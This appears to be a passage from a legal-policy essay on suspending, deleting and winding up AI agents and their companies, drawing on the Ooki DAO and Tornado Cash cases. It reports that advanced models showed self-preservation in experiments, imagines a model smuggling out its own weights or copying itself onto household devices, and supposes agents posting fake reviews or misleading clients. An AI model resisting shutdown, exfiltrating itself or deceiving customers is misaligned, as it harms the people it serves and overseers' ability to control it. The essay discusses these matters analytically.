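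A retired model may still be running. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its app and to developers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic has not promised to keep every retired model available. A court that ordered a company to "retire" a model would therefore have to specify whether anyone could still use it.

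Anthropic's promise lasts only as long as the company does. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the weights would be among its most valuable assets. Its creditors might want to sell them, and a buyer might not feel bound by the promise.

Keeping the weights could also be dangerous. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines Anthropic discovering that a model has dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one might smuggle them out. Haggstrom thinks Anthropic should then destroy the weights, despite its promise to keep them. This is a good argument for an exception, though Anthropic would have to decide how much danger justified an irreversible step.

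### Ooki DAO and Tornado Cash

American authorities have already tried to stop software that kept running without an ordinary company in charge. The two best-known cases involved smart contracts on a blockchain, not AI.

From 2019 to 2021, a company called bZeroX, LLC ran a platform on which people used borrowed money to bet on the prices of cryptocurrencies. In August 2021 it handed control to a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), later named Ooki DAO, whose members voted using digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US financial regulator, sued Ooki DAO in 2022 for running an illegal trading platform, and nobody appeared in court to defend it.

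On June 8, 2023, a federal judge in California entered a default judgment for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) against Ooki DAO, holding that it was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act (CFTC, 2023). The judge ordered Ooki DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website, and permanently banned it from trading and registration. The penalty was $214,514 for each of three violations, according to the law firm Hunton.

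The order also applied to companies that provided web hosting or domain names in the United States for Ooki DAO's sites. The Block's *CFTC wins Ooki DAO case* (2023) reports that these companies had to take the website down, preserve documents and tell the regulator about any other sites.

Treating Ooki DAO as a person gave the court a defendant but didn't stop the platform, which Hunton says was still operating at the time of the judgment. The judge's order targeted the website because the public needed it to reach the smart contracts. Losing the website would keep out most customers, but probably not someone who knew how to send instructions to the contracts directly. A foreign web host might also have ignored the order.

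Ooki DAO's members could have stopped the platform by voting to suspend trading or change the code. They had little reason to come forward, though, because the regulator had found bZeroX's founders liable in a separate order, partly as members of the DAO, for debts arising from its violations. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that the judgment against the DAO has limited force as a precedent because nobody argued the other side.

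Nobody could switch off the main programs of Tornado Cash, software that mixes many people's cryptocurrency together so that outsiders can't easily tell where a payment came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use the software, including those who only wanted privacy.

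Six users of Tornado Cash sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it, and a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The sanctions law let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person or organization had an interest. Tornado Cash's developers had given up the power to change or remove some of its smart contracts, and the court held that those contracts weren't property because nobody could own or control them. The court left it to Congress to decide whether to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

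The sanctions discouraged law-abiding users, but the contracts kept running and anyone with an internet connection could still reach them. The court's reasoning doesn't protect an ordinary AI agent, because somebody normally owns or controls the computer it runs on.

An agent on a provider's servers resembles Ooki DAO, because there are people who can turn it off. Open weights are more like Tornado Cash, since no one can recall every copy. But a downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it. Thousands of computers around the world keep a large blockchain running, while an AI agent needs particular machines, which the authorities can try to find.

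Finding the machines an AI runs on may become harder. Anthropic says its experiments suggest that small models may within months be able to copy themselves onto household devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens.

### Suspension, deletion and the right to a hearing

When a court stops an AI agent today, it has no legal duty to consider the agent's interests. Some people fear this would change if AI systems had rights. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down", as quoted in Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing*. He said that the most advanced models already showed signs of self-preservation in experiments.

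In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon say that Yuval Noah Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark share this concern. Tegmark, a physicist, coordinated a March 2026 declaration calling for a ban on legal personhood for AI. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (December 2026) reports that Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

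Alexander and Simon reply that the law might restrict a kill switch, which destroys a system, but would still allow an off-switch. An off-switch suspends the system and saves its weights and current state so that it can later continue where it stopped.

They see no problem when the legal person is a company, because the state can already dissolve companies. But somebody would still have to turn off the AI after the company was dissolved.

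Their main argument concerns AI systems that the law might one day recognize as persons the way it recognizes human beings. They do not think today's systems qualify, and they do not recommend building ones that would. They assume such a system would have a right to continued existence. Deleting it would violate that right, but suspending it would only restrict its liberty. Governments already restrict people's liberty through quarantine and involuntary psychiatric commitment.

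In one way, suspension is milder than either of these. A patient in quarantine loses weeks of her life, whereas a suspended AI would experience nothing and would not age.

The extent and timing of the system's hearing would depend on what it stood to lose. American courts have used a similar test since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighing the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and how far extra safeguards would reduce it, and the government's interest. A short suspension does the system little harm and officials can reverse it, so a hearing could come afterward. A deletion is permanent, so the hearing would have to come first.

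Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI without legal personhood could watch for warning signs and immediately suspend a dangerous system. They mention Scientist AI, a design Bengio has proposed, as a candidate. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended system would be unconscious, a representative it had chosen in advance would speak for it.

If the board extended the suspension, it would have to review the case at regular intervals, and the system's representative could appeal. The government might have to show at each review that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy. Without such reviews, a suspension could become permanent and amount to deletion.

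If the system had already caused serious harm, officials would suspend it, then hold a trial with a higher standard of proof. A court could order deletion only for a grave enough crime, and Alexander and Simon would apply the same standards as for the death penalty.

They expect the use of predictions to be the most controversial part, and a calculation shows why. Suppose the monitor watches a million AI persons, of which 100 are dangerous. If it catches 95 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless systems, it would suspend about 1,095 systems, roughly 1,000 of them harmless. Suspending them all for a day might be reasonable, but keeping them off for years without a hearing would not be.

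Alexander and Simon argue convincingly that rights need not prevent an emergency suspension, because the law already lets officials quarantine people before a full hearing. Bengio's statement is too broad if it includes temporary shutdowns. It is more persuasive about deletion, because a government might have to store a system it considered dangerous, keep defending that decision, and risk the theft that worries Haggstrom. Alexander and Simon accept that some risk would remain.

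They argue that this risk may be worth taking, because a system guaranteed to be turned back on would have less reason to resist being turned off. The guarantee would help only if the system believed it. In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel is less optimistic and thinks that even partial legal protections would hinder shutdown, testing and confinement. For instance, a developer that now restarts a model thousands of times a day during tests might need legal permission to do so.

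The proposal also works best for a system that exists in only one place. Alexander and Simon mention robots that keep their memory in their own hardware and cannot be backed up. A guard could suspend such a robot by turning it off. If a thousand copies of a system were running on servers in several countries, the authorities would have to find them all, and a court would have to decide whether one hearing was enough for all of them.

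### Paying creditors and finishing contracts

Neither shutting down the AI nor dissolving its company cancels the company's debts. Under Delaware's General Corporation Law, a dissolved corporation normally continues for three years to wind up its affairs, which includes selling its property, paying its debts and dealing with lawsuits. It cannot carry on its old business.

An ordinary Delaware corporation must have human directors, who can handle its closure. Delaware's draft bill would give that job to the AIC's member. Bayern's company with no members would have nobody to do it, so a creditor would have to ask a court to appoint a receiver, a person who takes control of the company's property.

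The receiver may first have trouble accessing the money. A bank will obey a court order, but only someone with the private key can move cryptocurrency. If the agent kept the key to $80,000 in its memory files, and an official deleted them to keep the agent off, the creditors would lose that money.

An A-corp would have a similar problem with its master key, because only signed acts bind the company. If the AI had the only copy of the key, switching off the AI would leave the company unable to sign a sale or settle a claim. A law creating A-corps should therefore let a court issue a new key to the receiver.

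A court should normally suspend the agent and save its files first, then give the keys to the receiver, and consider deletion only after the creditors have been paid. The files may contain the only full record of what the company has promised customers.

Unfinished contracts can greatly affect how much creditors receive. Suppose a court shuts down the agent running a wedding planning company for posting fake reviews, when 50 couples have each paid $10,000 in advance. The company has $300,000, but a lender has first claim on $60,000 of this and the receiver's work costs $40,000. That leaves $200,000 for couples who are owed $500,000, or 40 cents on the dollar.

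The receiver could instead pay a human planner $20,000 to finish the 30 nearly ready weddings, using another AI model and the old agent's notes. The other 20 couples would then share $180,000 against claims of $200,000, or 90 cents on the dollar.

Restarting the old agent might be cheaper still. The receiver could let it arrange seating and flowers but give it no access to money or review sites. That might be acceptable for an agent that posted fake reviews, but it would be a bad idea to let the investment firm's agent write to the clients it had misled.

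If a company runs out of money, limited liability normally protects its owners from having to pay its remaining debts. But if the owners took money out of a Delaware corporation after it was dissolved, creditors with valid claims may be able to recover some of it, up to the amount each owner received.

The agent's memory files may be worth money because they contain the company's customer list and everything the agent learned about the business. The receiver would have good reason to sell them to pay the couples. The buyer could then load the files into a model and put much the same agent back to work. To prevent this, the court would have to forbid the sale or order everything except the customer list deleted from the files. Either way, the couples would get less.
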